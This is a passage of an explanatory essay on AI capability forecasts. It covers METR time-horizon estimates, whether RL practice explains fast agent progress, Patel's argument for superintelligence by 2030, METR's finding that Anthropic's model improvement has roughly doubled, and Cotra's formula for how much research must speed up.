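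Even the recent growth rate is uncertain. If the horizon went from 12 hours in February to 40 in November, it doubled about every five months. But February's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon was 5.3 hours then, it doubled about every three months, and if it was 66, it shrank.

Agents may also be able to work on very long projects without having very long time horizons. Cotra points out that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide a project of several months into tasks of a few weeks each. If all long projects divided that neatly, agents that could consistently do 80 hours of work could make progress on projects of any size, provided they kept good records. They would need much less of the memory and learning that Patel considers essential. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project also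 rely on a shared, unwritten sense of its purpose, and because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

### What a fast rise can show about its cause

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% means that whatever held agents back in 2025 was not permanent. It is unclear from the rise alone what removed the obstacle, because between one model and the next a developer may change the pretraining data, the model's size, the amount of RL, the scaffold and how long the model may think.

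*METR time horizons now 10x year* links the recent fast growth in time horizons to RL. It estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a large share of computing spending. The larger that share is, the less room developers have to increase it. A developer that spends 1% of its computing budget on RL can increase that amount tenfold by moving another 9% of the budget, but one that already spends half can at most double it without a larger budget.

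If that account is right, agents improved quickly because they got much more practice, as the training-gap explanation predicts. A slowdown would then not prove that agents had reached a ceiling, because scores on the learning curve can also flatten over time when the amount of training *x* is growing more slowly, even if the ceiling *C* is still far away. Outsiders could separate these causes if a lab published scores for versions of one model that differed only in the amount of agentic training, but labs have commercial reasons not to publish them.

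Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Naam estimated that the leading models in September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated METR-style figure. Naam discusses the objection that some tasks inside the company may be impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon would be much too short. The gap is probably smaller than 133-fold, but a forecast based on METR's suite could still be years too early for ordinary work.

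### Why Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

Until recently, forecasters who thought agents needed only more practice generally expected automation soon, while those who thought something was missing expected it to take longer. In November 2026 Patel departed from this pattern by shortening his forecast without changing his view of what models lack. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible. He says models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that he has spent a year and a half arguing that their weak learning limits their usefulness.

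His argument has five steps:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers can be checked, as its results in mathematics show.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems, because a lab mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better.
3. AI should therefore match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.
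4. Automated research will then fit as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year.
5. Better learning methods tend to work in many fields, so this progress will also supply the abilities that models now lack.

Kokotajlo had made much the same argument in reply to Patel in 2025. He agreed that continual learning was missing, but thought that once AI could do the programming, research would speed up and an advance that seemed due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Patel still thinks continual learning is missing, but has adopted Kokotajlo's reasoning about how soon it will arrive.

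According to this argument, progress on checkable problems can lead to the missing abilities even if practice at those problems does not teach them directly. A developer could use today's agents, without changing them, to search for a better learning method, then train different agents with that method.

### Whether AI research is checkable

Ord objects to drawing broad conclusions from AI's results in mathematics, because there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that new concepts matter less in AI research, where a method that works is valuable even if nobody understands why. His example is the transformer. Researchers had identified its main ingredient before 2017, and Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Patel expects AI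 to be good at finding such combinations of existing ideas, since it is persistent and knows many neighbouring fields.

A computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, but a new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so checking it can require an expensive training run. Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave some RL methods more computing power.

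Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected instead that the hardest part of the research is defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel answered that good measures exist, and that pretraining already has one, the error in predicting unseen text. He suggested two others, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had commissioned of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field.

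The gain score in Continual Learning Bench is the kind of measure Patel needs for continual learning, but the benchmark's sequences are short, and his standard was the understanding an editor has after six months. Measuring that directly would take six months for each result, and a faster substitute might measure something else.

Current agents are also uneven as researchers. They can evidently do some jobs that take a person several days, yet fail at most of another kind that takes an afternoon. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, OpenAI's agents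 finished only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

Judgement is weaker still, though improving. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Wu's objection is about the ability to choose what to measure, so further improvement on this task would help Patel's case most.

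### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks studying the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

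The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other labs' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

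Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

A small experiment points the same way. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with only one task, which had an exact measure of success.

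### From twice as fast to six times as fast

Patel's fourth step requires progress to be about six times as fast, much more than a doubling, because it fits the progress from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026 into one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why overall progress is hard to speed up. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because developers use more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they have to make up for the computing power, which grows as before. The reasoning amounts to

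$$f = m + (m - 1)\frac{g_C}{g_A}$$

Here *m* is how many times faster overall progress becomes, *g_A* and *g_C* are the original growth rates from better methods and from more computing power, and *f* is how many times faster the methods must improve. To double the pace of overall progress, *f* must be 3 if the two rates were equal and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as computing power.

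Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour speeds up, researchers must work *f*² times as fast to make progress *f* times as fast. Cotra's rounded estimate for doubling the pace of progress is that they must work 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

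The same formula gives an *f* of 8.5 to 11 for a sixfold acceleration, so researchers would have to work roughly 70 to 120 times as fast. Vast numbers of AI researchers might manage that. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Patel's forecast requires the speed-up to grow far beyond anything METR has measured.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts it will grow in this way. Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan argues that handing over tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. People still do the work between the tasks,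 which is hard to specify. METR's finding is some evidence against this view, because METR measured improvement in the models, not just more activity.

The fifth step, from better research to the missing abilities, has the least direct evidence. Patel points out that reasoning models, first built for school mathematics and simple coding, proved useful in many other fields. But they are also the clearest example of uneven progress, because they later solved famous problems but still could not edit his videos. METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic could double its pace on those without getting closer to an agent that learns a job.

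### Erdil's slower forecast

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, helped write the argument that agents mainly lack practice, yet his dates are later than Patel's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a burst of AI-driven research that produces AI better than any human expert) will happen before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo gives the explosion more than a 50% chance, and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

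Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens when the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use those resources so much more efficiently that research keeps accelerating, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data disappear along the way. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that this process would continue through many tenfold improvements before it stopped. The calculation from Cotra's assumptions somewhat supports Erdil's caution, since a large acceleration would have to come mostly from labour if computing power does not grow faster too.

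A forecaster's date therefore no longer shows which explanation they accept. Erdil can believe that practice will eventually produce the missing skills and still expect the enormous amount required to take until 2040. Superintelligence arriving in 2028 would not by itself prove the training-gap explanation, because automated researchers might have achieved it by inventing a new way to learn.

The many forecasts that shifted to earlier dates in November are also less independent than they look. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Patel, the AI Futures Project (which published *AI 2027*), and others revised their dates after METR's report. Mowshowitz thinks they should have done so sooner, since the labs had been reporting rapid acceleration for months, but still puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%.

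Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Besides testing Erdil's timing, the games could show whether AI can learn quickly without further training. An agent would demonstrate this if it mastered a newly released game in a few hours of play with its weights fixed. If it needed thousands of practice runs first, its success would show only that an agent can master a game through extensive practice.
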